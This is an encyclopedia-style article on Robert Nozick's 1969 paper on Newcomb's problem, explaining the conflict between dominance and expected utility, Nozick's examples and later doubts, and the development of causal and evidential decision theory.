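# Nozick's 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice"

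## The puzzle and the two principles in conflict

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The agent faces two boxes. A being with a long record of predicting people's choices has already either put a million dollars in one of them or left it empty, depending on what it expects this agent to do. Two rules of rational choice that both seem nearly self-evident lead to opposite conclusions about which boxes to take. The American philosopher Robert Nozick published the first account of the puzzle in his 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

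William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* dates it to 1960. Nozick heard of it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin Kruskal, a professor of astrophysical sciences at Princeton. According to the obituary in Slate (2002), this was at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". He discussed the puzzle in his Princeton dissertation of that year, *The Normative Theory of Individual Choice*, but the paper appeared later, in a volume of essays in honour of the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The volume is dated 1969, though some writers, including Nozick, cite it as 1970. Nozick opened the paper almost apologetically, saying that the problem was someone else's, that his own attempts to solve it did not satisfy him, and that he hoped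 a reader would solve it so that he could stop returning to it.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the acts available to the agent, and the columns are the possible states of the world. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state, along with its utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome.

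The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the subject with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he should not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attaches utilities to the same story:

| | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
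| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

The student is relying on the dominance principle, under which one should choose an act over another if it gives a better outcome in every state. Not studying is better by 4 in the left column and by 6 in the right, so it dominates studying, and he doesn't need to consider how likely he is to pass.

Dominance also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory that Nozick's paper discusses. Two people who cannot communicate must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

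The student's argument is plainly bad, because studying makes him more likely to pass. To bring that in we need conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A (which must not be zero). Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not. The expected-utility principle is to choose the act whose outcomes have the highest average utility, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. In the version that matters for Nozick, the weights are the probabilities of the states given the act:

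EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

Here u(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A when S₁ holds, and each additional column in the table adds a term. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. He should therefore study, although not studying has the higher utility in both columns.

### The boxes and the predictor

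Nozick restated the puzzle in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a Scientific American column that Martin Gardner gave over mostly to Nozick's comments on readers' letters. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). A predictor, whom Nozick imagines as a graduate student from another planet testing a theory of human psychology, has already forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the second box if the forecast was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that you would take both. You choose after the predictor has done this. You know all this, and the predictor knows that you know it. As far as you know, the predictor has never been wrong about you or about the many other people who have faced the same boxes.

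Later retellings often omit a further condition. If the predictor foresees that you will leave the choice to chance, say by tossing a coin, it does not put the million in the box. You then get $1,000 or nothing, depending on the toss, for an average of $500. Without this condition, you might hope to escape prediction by randomizing.

Both boxes are closed in Nozick's version. Many later versions make the $1,000 box transparent, but Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that this does not change the structure of the problem.

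Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone found it "perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but they split nearly evenly over what that was, and many on each side thought the other side was just being silly. Among the magazine readers who wrote to Gardner, one box was the more popular choice. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, 5 proposed some form of cheating, and 4 argued that the predictor could not exist. Nozick's poll was informal and Gardner's correspondents were not a representative sample, so neither count shows how people in general would choose, but together they show that both answers have many confident supporters.

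The case for taking one box compares the average payoffs of the two choices. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only "enormous confidence" in it, so Schmidtz and Wright assume 90% for the arithmetic. Utility here is measured in dollars. If you take one box, there is a 0.9 probability that the predictor foresaw it and the million is there, for an average of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If you take both, there is a 0.1 probability of $1,001,000 and a 0.9 probability of $1,000, for an average of $101,000, or almost $800,000 less.

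One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even with a far worse predictor. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser. One-boxing averages 1,000,000p, two-boxing averages 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, and the two are equal at p = 0.5005, hardly better than a coin. Many of Gardner's readers worked this out and saw no puzzle left. Nozick observed that they were counting utility in dollars, and that the cutoff would be different for someone who values a second thousand dollars less than the first. William Riker, a political scientist at Rochester, went further and suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick was not persuaded, because people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about ordinary gambles for the same sums, and those gambles are how one would find out what money is worth to them.

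Not every kind of predictive accuracy supports one-boxing. Isaac Levi showed in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright note, that a 90% chance of your taking one box given that the predictor forecast it does not imply a 90% chance of that forecast given that you take one box. The expected-utility calculation uses only the second probability. An overall success rate can also mislead. According to Slate's obituary, a being who forecast one-boxing every time would have been right about more than 70% of Gardner's readers. But such a being would also put the million in the box for everybody, so taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more by any calculation. One-boxing has the higher expected value only if the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because the $1,000 a one-boxer gives up is a thousandth of the prize.

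The case for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out, and your choice cannot change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. You are $1,000 better off either way, so by dominance you should take both, however accurate the predictor is.

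A convinced two-boxer expects to find the second box empty and go home with $1,000. She still thinks that taking both boxes is right, because taking only the second would leave her with nothing. Nozick therefore thought that many one-boxers among Gardner's readers dismissed two-boxing too easily when they took it for an attempt to outwit the predictor and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it.

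### Two ways to divide the states

The student's mistake suggests that the trouble may lie in the columns. Schmidtz and Wright set out the puzzle in two tables with the same acts and the same four possible payoffs. In one, the states are what the predictor forecast, or equivalently whether the million is there:

| | Million there | Million not there |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
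| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the other, the states are whether the forecast is right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two-boxing dominates in the money table, where the columns show whether the million is there. Neither choice dominates in the accuracy table, where the columns show whether the prediction is right, because one-boxing is better if it is right and two-boxing is better if it is wrong. Both tables describe the same choice, since the prediction is right if you take one box and the million is there, or if you take both and it is not. The payoffs are also the same, except that the two in the bottom row have changed places. The dominance principle therefore favors two-boxing under one description and neither option under the other, which puts it in some difficulty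 unless there is a reason to prefer one of the descriptions.

How serious the difficulty is depends on how the probabilities are assigned. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), each column has a single probability that applies to every row. Under this rule, which choice has the higher expected value depends on which columns are used. In the money table, if x is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever x is. In the accuracy table, with a probability of 0.9 for the left column, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

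Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removed that dependence. Jeffrey used two tables: one for the desirability of each outcome, and another for the probability of each state given each act, so that the probabilities in a column can vary from row to row. For the boxes, with a 90% predictor, the second table is this:

| | Million there | Million not there |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.9 | 0.1 |
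| Take both boxes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each entry by the payoff in the same place in the money table and adding along the rows again gives totals of $900,000 and $101,000. The accuracy table gives the same totals because it contains the same products in a different order. With Jeffrey's weights, the division of the states no longer affects expected utility, though it still affects dominance. Philosophers later called Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory (EDT) to distinguish it from causal decision theory (CDT), which developed in response to Nozick's paper.

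### Restricting dominance to independent states

The first repair Nozick considers is to use dominance only when every state is probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that its probability is the same whichever act the agent does. Otherwise, the agent should maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities. Nozick had suggested this rule in his dissertation, with some reservations because of Newcomb's example, and Jeffrey had suggested it too.

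He illustrates the need for it with a bare table of utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Act 2 | 8 | 3 |

Act 1 dominates Act 2. But suppose that State 1 has a probability of 0.1 given Act 1 and 0.9 given Act 2. Then Act 1 is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and Act 2 is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. Someone who picks Act 1 because it dominates makes the same mistake as the student who skips his studying. He will most likely end up with 4, whereas Act 2 would most likely have brought him 8.

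When the states are independent, nothing of the kind can happen. Each state then has one probability for both acts, and the difference between their expected utilities is

P(S₁) × [u(A, S₁) − u(B, S₁)] + P(S₂) × [u(A, S₂) − u(B, S₂)]

If A dominates B, both brackets are positive, so the sum is too. Under the rule, dominance is therefore a shortcut that picks the same act as expected utility without requiring probability estimates.

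Nozick also applied the conditional formula to an extreme case in which the states are the acts themselves. Act A brings a splendid prize in the state "I do B" and a poor one in the state "I do A". Act B brings a good prize in the state "I do A" and the same poor one in the state "I do B". Whatever the person does, he gets the poor prize. If he tosses a fair coin to decide, each state has probability one half, and a mechanical calculation using these probabilities ranks A above B because of prizes he cannot win. Conditional probabilities give those impossible outcomes zero weight, so the two acts come out equal, as they should.

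The rule also settles the problem posed by the two tables. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of chooser, then "prediction right" is independent of the acts, but "million there" is not, because its probability is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Both sets of states can be independent of the acts only if the predictor is right exactly half the time, and in that case expected utility also favours two-boxing, by $501,000 to $500,000. With any better predictor, the rule forbids using dominance in the money table, and the accuracy table has no dominant act. The choice must then be made by expected utility, which favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above the break-even point.

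So the rule explains the student's error, reconciles the two principles and gives a definite answer about the boxes. Nozick stated the rule but rejected it, because an act can change the probability we should assign to a state without influencing the state.

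## Nozick's case for taking both boxes, and his later doubts

### A disease and a choice of career

Nozick challenged the independence rule with the case of a man who knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties. He carried only the dominant gene for it, so all his children will get the disease. T did not have the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to behave as scholars and intellectuals do. S had this tendency, and neither T nor the man's mother did. The man must decide between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he will die young.

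Some invented utilities show the conflict:

| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | 10 | 100 |
| Baseball | 5 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in both columns. But choosing it is evidence that he has the scholarly tendency, and therefore the gene, and therefore that S is his father. Suppose the probability that S is his father is 0.9 given graduate school and 0.1 given baseball. Then graduate school is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and baseball is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 95 = 86. Since the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, under the rule he cannot appeal to dominance and should play baseball.

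Nozick, retelling the case in Gardner's column, called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The identity of the man's father was settled long ago. Choosing baseball would change everyone's estimate of who the father is, including the man's own, but it would not remove a gene he already has. He would be more optimistic about his health but have a career he likes less.

The student from the previous section who skipped studying also chose the dominant act when the probabilities favored the other one, and in his case the probabilities were the right guide. The independence rule doesn't distinguish the two cases. They differ because studying helps cause a pass, while choosing baseball does nothing to make the father healthy.

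Nozick admitted in a footnote that the example was "not fully satisfactory". The man knows that he prefers the academic life, and this preference should be as strong a sign of the tendency as the choice itself. If he picks baseball because of the calculation, he still has that preference, so the probability that S is his father would be about the same whichever career he chose. Graduate school would then have the higher expected utility, and an evidential decision theorist could agree with the obvious verdict while still using conditional probabilities.

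Nozick wrote that restoring the conflict would require a tendency that a person's preferences do not reveal, so that only the parents' genes or the actual decision could reveal it. Deciding against the act would also have to still indicate that the tendency is absent, even when the person decided that way for expected-utility reasons. He did not see how to work out the details coherently for this example.

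### The vaccine and the two brothers

Newcomb's predictor foresees a choice that the agent makes while thinking about the predictor. A close parallel should share some of this circularity, which the disease case may seem to lack. In his Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) explained that he had tried to build "a certain reflexivity" into his examples, which made them more complicated than the ones other writers used later.

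In one of these examples, about a vaccine, one action dominates but the argument from probability favours the other. Nozick thought it clear that the person should choose the dominant action. He admitted in a note, however, that he had briefly felt he had "succeeded too well" in constructing the case, and that perhaps the non-dominant action was right after all.

Another example puts two brothers in a prisoner's dilemma. The sentences that Nozick used in the lectures to present the dilemma will do for the arithmetic. The table gives the years that Brother I will serve:

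| | Brother II stays silent | Brother II confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brother I stays silent | 2 | 12 |
| Brother I confesses | 0 | 10 |

Confessing saves Brother I two years whatever his brother does, so it is the dominant action. The example also includes an inherited tendency to choose the dominant action. If Brother I confesses, he almost certainly has the gene for this tendency, and a brother with the same gene will almost certainly confess as well. Nozick pointed out that one brother's act is weaker evidence of the other's act than of the gene, because the inference to the other's act has an extra step.

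Suppose the brothers either both have the gene or both lack it, and that each step holds with probability 0.95, for silence as well as for confession. The probability that they act alike is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Brother I can expect 0.905 × 10 = 9.05 years if he confesses, and 0.905 × 2 + 0.095 × 12 = 2.95 years if he stays silent, about six years fewer. But his silence cannot change his brother's genes or affect his brother's choice, and Nozick thought it clear that these conditional probabilities should not persuade him to stay silent.

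Schmidtz and Wright observe that the gene is not essential. Two like-minded prisoners may reach the same decision because the same reasoning convinces each of them separately, and one prisoner's cooperation is still only evidence of the other's. But if the prisoners play many rounds and each can respond to what the other did last time, cooperating now encourages cooperation later, and the same conditional probability becomes a good reason to cooperate.

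### Influence in place of evidence

Nozick concluded that dominance can be a sound guide even where the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, as long as the acts do not influence which state obtains. In that case, the fact that an act is evidence about the state gives no reason for or against doing it. Schmidtz and Wright explain why the expected-utility formula works so well elsewhere. A probabilistic link between an act and a state is normally a sign that the act influences the state, and we are right to treat it as one until we learn that there is no influence.

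With influence and probability separated, there are four combinations:

| | Probabilities of the states differ between acts | Probabilities are the same for every act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts influence the states | Studying for an exam | Absent from Nozick's 1969 chart |
| Acts do not influence the states | The disease, the two brothers, the boxes | A bet on a coin toss |

In the 1969 paper, Nozick sorted decision problems into numbered cases in a three-row chart. In case (I) the acts influence the states, and the unrestricted use of dominance fails, as it does for the student. Nozick counted this against Savage, whose theory makes dominance a general postulate. In cases (III) and (IV) the probabilities of the states vary with the act even though the act doesn't influence them. Nozick rejected Jeffrey's universal use of conditional probabilities because of these cases, but raised no such objection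 for cases (I) and (II). The problem with Jeffrey's rule is therefore broader than its clash with dominance. When acts have no influence on the states, the rule treats good news as a benefit, whether or not one of the acts is dominant.

Neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's could easily accommodate the correction. Savage seemed to have deliberately left himself no way to distinguish case (I) from the others. Jeffrey considered it a virtue of his theory that it did without certain notions, but those seemed to Nozick to be the notions needed to distinguish the cases.

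Nozick wrote in a note that he had used "influence", "affect" and similar words without explanation and often interchangeably. He expected that a detailed treatment would show that his own quick statements "are not, strictly speaking, correct". He considered only choices between two acts and ignored problems in which some acts influence the state and others do not.

By 1991 Nozick had also noticed the gap in the chart, and he credited this to an example by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An act can influence a state and still leave its probability unchanged. If a medicine lowers the risk of a fever but mostly people at high risk take it, those who take it and those who don't may fall ill at the same rate. Nozick said it had not occurred to him in 1969 to develop the distinction between influence and probability into complete rival theories of decision.

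### His verdict, and his question to one-boxers

When Nozick returns to the boxes in the 1969 paper, his answer depends on how the predictor works. If your choice causes the money to have been there, through backwards causation, you should take only the second box. The same holds if the predictor looks into the future and sees what you do, since it is then no more likely to be wrong than a bystander who watches you open the box. Nozick saw no problem in either version.

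Nozick then set both versions aside and supposed that the predictor examines you beforehand with complicated apparatus and applies a theory to your state to predict your choice. That state helps explain both the prediction and your later choice, but the choice does not help explain the prediction. He believed that one should take both boxes under these conditions.

Nozick did not expect to convince anyone, and suspected that an adequate solution would have to go much deeper. He assumed one-boxers would agree that a person should follow dominance against the probabilities in the vaccine case and the case of the two brothers, so he asked them what makes it right to follow dominance in those cases but wrong with the boxes.

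Nozick also tried to explain why the boxes feel different from the disease case, even to someone who grants that there is no backward influence. In his notes, he connects the feeling with how we explain the contents of the box. The million is there because the predictor believed that you would take one box, so we mention your act when we explain why the money is there. This makes it seem that the act itself helped to put it there. But we mention the act only as the content of a belief, and people can have beliefs about acts that never take place. The disease case doesn't create the same impression, because we can explain who the man's father is without mentioning the man's career.

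This is a plausible account of the illusion, if it is one. Alternatively, some one-boxers may not fully believe the stipulation that their choice has no influence. Schmidtz and Wright say that they would take both boxes if they knew the causal structure, but only the second box if they could not rule out that the choice affected the prediction. If r is the probability that the choice determines the contents, one-boxing gains $999,000 with probability r and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is the better bet whenever r is above one in a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright add that they would take both boxes if the closed one became transparent, which would remove the doubt about influence without changing the payoffs.

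Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. A predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns in people to become accurate enough that the two principles conflict, and Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes against such a predictor. But near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where the right processing is enough for a mind, someone deliberating could not tell whether he was the participant or the simulation, and taking one box would be right even by causal standards. If so, Nozick's verdict is least secure for the nearly infallible predictor he described.

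### The letters of 1974

Gardner's readers gave Nozick many attempted answers, some with parallel cases of their own. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, thought the problem had the same structure as one in which the human moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert, of the National Research Council of Canada, compared it to a case in which the human acts first, an observer tries to communicate the act to a mind-reader in the next room, and the mind-reader then guesses.

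Nozick replied that finding a similar, easy case is not enough to settle a hard one, because whatever makes one harder might also be a reason to decide them differently. Whoever offers the parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and that explanation must not include a reason to decide it differently. Nozick accepted the same obligation for his own examples and referred readers to the attempt in his paper. By this standard, the disease case alone shows only that a probabilistic link is not always a reason to act. To show that one should take both boxes, two-boxers must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems different.

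Other readers denied that the contents are fixed before the choice. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, suggested that the box might be like an electron that has not gone through either slit in particular until someone measures it. Nozick asked him to imagine that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. On Kalelkar's view, this should change the decision problem significantly, but it doesn't seem to.

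Several correspondents said that such a predictor might force us to accept backward causation. Newcomb thought he could challenge this view with a variant in which the predictor leaves a slip of paper with a number on it, and you get the million only if the number is prime. His objection was that your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick, who didn't believe in backward causation himself, replied that someone who did need only say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down.

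Some of the letter-writers also based their choice on when the forecast was made. If it came before they had considered the problem, they would take both boxes. If it came after they had begun to think about it, they would try to settle on one box, though a few hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that these few underestimated the predictor. Choosing by timing in this way fits the influence criterion, because deliberation can affect a forecast only by preceding it. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the puzzle that participants have ample time to think after the boxes are filled.

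Some readers called the conditions impossible, because no being could gather every light signal about to reach your eyes unless information travelled faster than light. Others called them inconsistent, arguing that predictable decisions are not free and that the puzzle therefore both grants and denies a real choice. Nozick found this objection hard to press, since the things the being predicts appear to be choices. Some readers proposed cheating, including the editor of a veterans' magazine, who wanted to scan the boxes first. Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes to affirm free will, though he expected this to cost him a million dollars.

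Nozick complained that the two-boxers among the correspondents had barely tried to explain what was wrong with the opposing argument. He named one exception, the economist William Bamberger, who objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs open to one person. Nozick noted that this doesn't settle the original question, because one still has to decide which probabilities to use for that person.

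### Decision value

By his Tanner Lectures of November 1991, which he reworked in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick no longer thought that either argument should settle the choice alone. He changed his mind because of the amount in the first box, which had received little attention. The dominance argument is just as strong if that box holds one dollar, or one cent, as if it holds $1,000. But few people would take both boxes to gain a dollar, giving no weight to the near certainty of a million if they leave the first box.

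The argument for taking only the second box has the same weakness. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars, taking only the second box has an expected value of $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of X + $10,000, where X is the amount in the first box. Taking only the second box therefore has the higher expected value for any X below $980,000. Nozick doubted that many people would comfortably leave $900,000 behind because of this calculation. He inferred that nobody has complete confidence in the argument that seems to persuade them in the original problem.

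He proposed to weigh the two together. The causally expected utility of an act, CEU, uses probabilities that reflect what the act influences. The evidentially expected utility, EEU, uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The decision value of an act A is

DV(A) = W_c × CEU(A) + W_e × EEU(A)

where the W's are weights, and the agent should choose the act with the highest total. Nozick first introduced the weights as degrees of confidence in the two principles. He then went further and said that both principles are legitimate, so that the weights measure the force each deserves and would remain even if all uncertainty went away.

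The formula predicts the switching. Taking both boxes is better by X on the causal calculation, and taking one box is better by $980,000 − X on the evidential one. If the weights add up to 1, the agent should take both boxes when X is more than $980,000 × W_e. Someone with an evidential weight of one quarter would switch at $245,000. This arithmetic is awkward for two-boxers, because a person who takes both boxes when the first holds $1,000 but only one when it holds $1 must have an evidential weight between about one in a million and one in a thousand, which is very little for a principle with a legitimate claim.

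Nozick also argued against relying on a single principle because the best one for an agent depends on what the world is like. He imagined pills that turn people into consistent followers of one principle or the other. In a world full of Newcomb problems with large prizes, the evidential pill can be expected to make its takers richer, so the causal principle itself recommends taking it. In a world full of cases like the disease, followers of the evidential principle keep giving up real benefits to avoid bad omens, so the evidential principle recommends the causal pill.

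The full formula has a third term, W_s × SU(A), for symbolic utility. An act can have value because of what it stands for, apart from anything it causes or indicates. For example, Nozick suggests that when people compare rescuing a trapped miner with spending on accident prevention, they may value the rescue effort for more than the lives it saves. He kept this term separate because symbolic value need not shrink in proportion to probability. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all.

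Any positive weight on EEU gives some force to the reasoning that Nozick had called wild. He acknowledged that in 1969 he had thought it absurd to give such considerations any weight, but he now pointed to Calvinists, who looked in their own conduct for signs that God had chosen them, though they did not think conduct could cause the choice. Their reasoning had large effects on history, but that does not make it good reasoning. With the utilities used above for the disease, the man should give up graduate school if his evidential weight is more than about 0.07. One-boxing for the usual sums requires a weight of only about 0.001, so a weight between the two gives both popular verdicts, one box and graduate school. But if the man values a long life a hundred times as much, and his preference for the academic career stays the same, the threshold for choosing baseball falls to about 0.0007. Anyone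 whose fixed weights favour one box must then also choose baseball, even though baseball cannot prevent the disease.

Nozick allowed that the weights might vary with the type of decision, and said he would welcome a theory to specify them. Such a theory would have to explain why evidence should get more weight in Newcomb's problem than in the disease case, which is the question he had put to one-boxers in 1969.

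## Causal and evidential decision theory since 1972

Nozick argued in 1969 that a decision should take into account an act's influence on a state rather than its value as evidence, but he offered no formula for expected utility to match. Robert Stalnaker, who had recently come across Nozick's paper, supplied one in a letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis on 21 May 1972. Lewis and others built causal decision theory on the same idea, and defenders of Jeffrey's formula replied.

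### Stalnaker's formula

Philosophers now usually write Jeffrey's evidential formula with a V:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

Stalnaker, in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), changed only the weights. In place of P(S | A) he put P(A > S), the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A:

U(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(A > S₂) × u(A, S₂)

The formulas agree about the student and his exam, because he would be more likely to pass if he studied, but they disagree about the boxes. Let q be the agent's probability, before she chooses, that the million is there. Her choice makes no difference to the contents, so q is also the probability that the million would be there if she took one box or if she took both. The totals are then the same as those Savage's rule gives in the money table, 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for both, so two-boxing is worth $1,000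 more whatever q is.

Unlike Savage's rule, Stalnaker's formula gives the same answer in the accuracy table. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be right with probability q, and if she took both, it would be right with probability 1 − q. Those weights produce the same two totals as before, so expected utility and dominance agree. Stalnaker could therefore apply expected utility to every decision without Nozick's restrictions.

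He wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat an act's evidential value as a reason to do it. After choosing, a person should bet that she has missed the million if she took both boxes, and that she has won it if she took only one. But a two-boxer has no reason to regret her choice, because taking one box would have changed the fair odds on that bet without changing what was in the boxes.

### What counts as influence

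In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper brought Stalnaker's proposal to a wider audience and distinguished two quantities, V and U. V measures how welcome the news of an act would be. U measures how far the agent can expect the act to achieve what she wants, and they held that agents should maximise U. One-boxing has the higher V because if you learn that you will take one box, you can infer that you will probably soon be rich.

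Some causal decision theorists define influence using counterfactuals, statements such as "if I did this, that would happen". A state is outside an agent's influence if it would obtain whatever she did, or would fail to obtain whatever she did. The contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem meet this condition, but a student's exam result does not if it depends on whether she studies.

This works as long as there is a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where there may be no such fact. You are offered a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each has probability zero, so U rates the bet at zero, no worse than turning it down, even though the bet is sure to lose money.

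Lewis avoided the problem in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory". He used what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now, and it can specify the chance of a result where the result itself is not settled. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with K₁, K₂ and so on for the hypotheses, his formula is

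U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + …

The weights are the agent's unconditional probabilities for the hypotheses. For Lewis, an act influences an event if the event's chance would have been different had the agent not done the act.

A case from Stalnaker's letter shows how this handles someone who does not know whether he has any influence. A man is deciding whether to smoke. He thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the inclination to smoke. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to him and cancer costs him 10, that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, and that he has no idea whether he has the gene:

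| Hypothesis | Probability | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking would raise his risk from 20% to 80% | 0.5 | −7 | −2 |
| He has the gene, and his risk is 80% either way | 0.25 | −7 | −8 |
| He lacks the gene, and his risk is 20% either way | 0.25 | −1 | −2 |

Smoking averages −5.5 and not smoking −3.5, so he should not smoke. If the causal explanation has probability h, not smoking is better by 6h − 1, so he should smoke only if h is below one in six. V is higher by 5 for not smoking whatever h is, because the statistics are the same under both explanations. This assumes that the gene, if it is the explanation, is present in all smokers and nobody else.

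### A predictor who is certain to be right

The counterfactuals are hardest to judge when the predictor cannot be wrong. Suppose you have taken both boxes and have your $1,000. Gallow observes that many people can hear two incompatible statements as true. The first is that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have a million dollars. The second is that if you had taken one box, the prediction would still have been two boxes and you would have nothing. Accepting the first statement means reasoning back from the choice to its causes, which Lewis called backtracking. CDT rules this out by holding fixed everything the choice does not influence.

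The formulas state the two-boxer's position exactly but don't prove it. If a one-boxer asks why she should read the counterfactual that way, the two-boxer will answer that only influence matters, which is what the one-boxer disputes.

With a perfect predictor, V is $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and some philosophers hold that the choice is between those sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Howard Sobel, replies that someone who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. That reply requires the agent to give weight to $1,001,000, a sum she is certain nobody will get. In his example where the states were the acts themselves, Nozick thought it a mistake to count prizes that a person cannot win. A causal theorist can answer that winning those prizes was logically impossible, whereas someone facing a full box is physically able to take the other one too. It also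 seems odd for a verdict to change when accuracy rises from 99.9999% to 100%, which gives one-boxers and two-boxers alike a reason to keep the verdict they reached at the lower figure.

### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists accept the causal verdicts and deny that V conflicts with them. In the smoking case, suppose the man is sure that the gene is responsible and that it works by causing a desire to smoke. If he feels the desire, he already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more. His risk is 80% either way, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. If he does not feel it, the values are −1 and −2. Either way, smoking has the higher V, just as it has the higher U. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this is called the "tickle" defence because the agent can notice a sign of the gene. Nozick had anticipated the point in his footnote to the disease case.

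Ellery Eells gave the argument its general form. As Huttegger recounts in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows T, a description of those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the state from her act, so P(S | A and T) = P(S | T) for every act. The weights in V are then the same in both rows, and she should take both boxes. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells concluded that EDT gives the same prescriptions as dominance and CDT. On this view, one-boxers cannot answer Nozick's question because the cases do not differ.

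An evidentialist could instead apply the defence to the disease case but not to Newcomb's problem. The man choosing a career can tell that he prefers the academic life, but the predictor may detect something that introspection cannot reveal. This is probably the best answer to Nozick available to a one-boxer who relies on V, but it commits her to giving up graduate school in any version of the disease case where introspection cannot reveal the tendency either.

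The tickle defence works only for agents who know their own motives, and many do not. Stalnaker stipulated that his smoker could not independently find out whether he had the disposition. Lewis objected that a theory of decision should also apply to people with imperfect self-knowledge. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he also pointed out that anyone still deliberating must lack some self-knowledge, because a person who fully knew her beliefs, desires and standards of rationality would already know what she was going to do. Neal excludes the tickle by making it a condition of Newcomb's problem that nothing participants know, including which way they are leaning, should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right given their choice.

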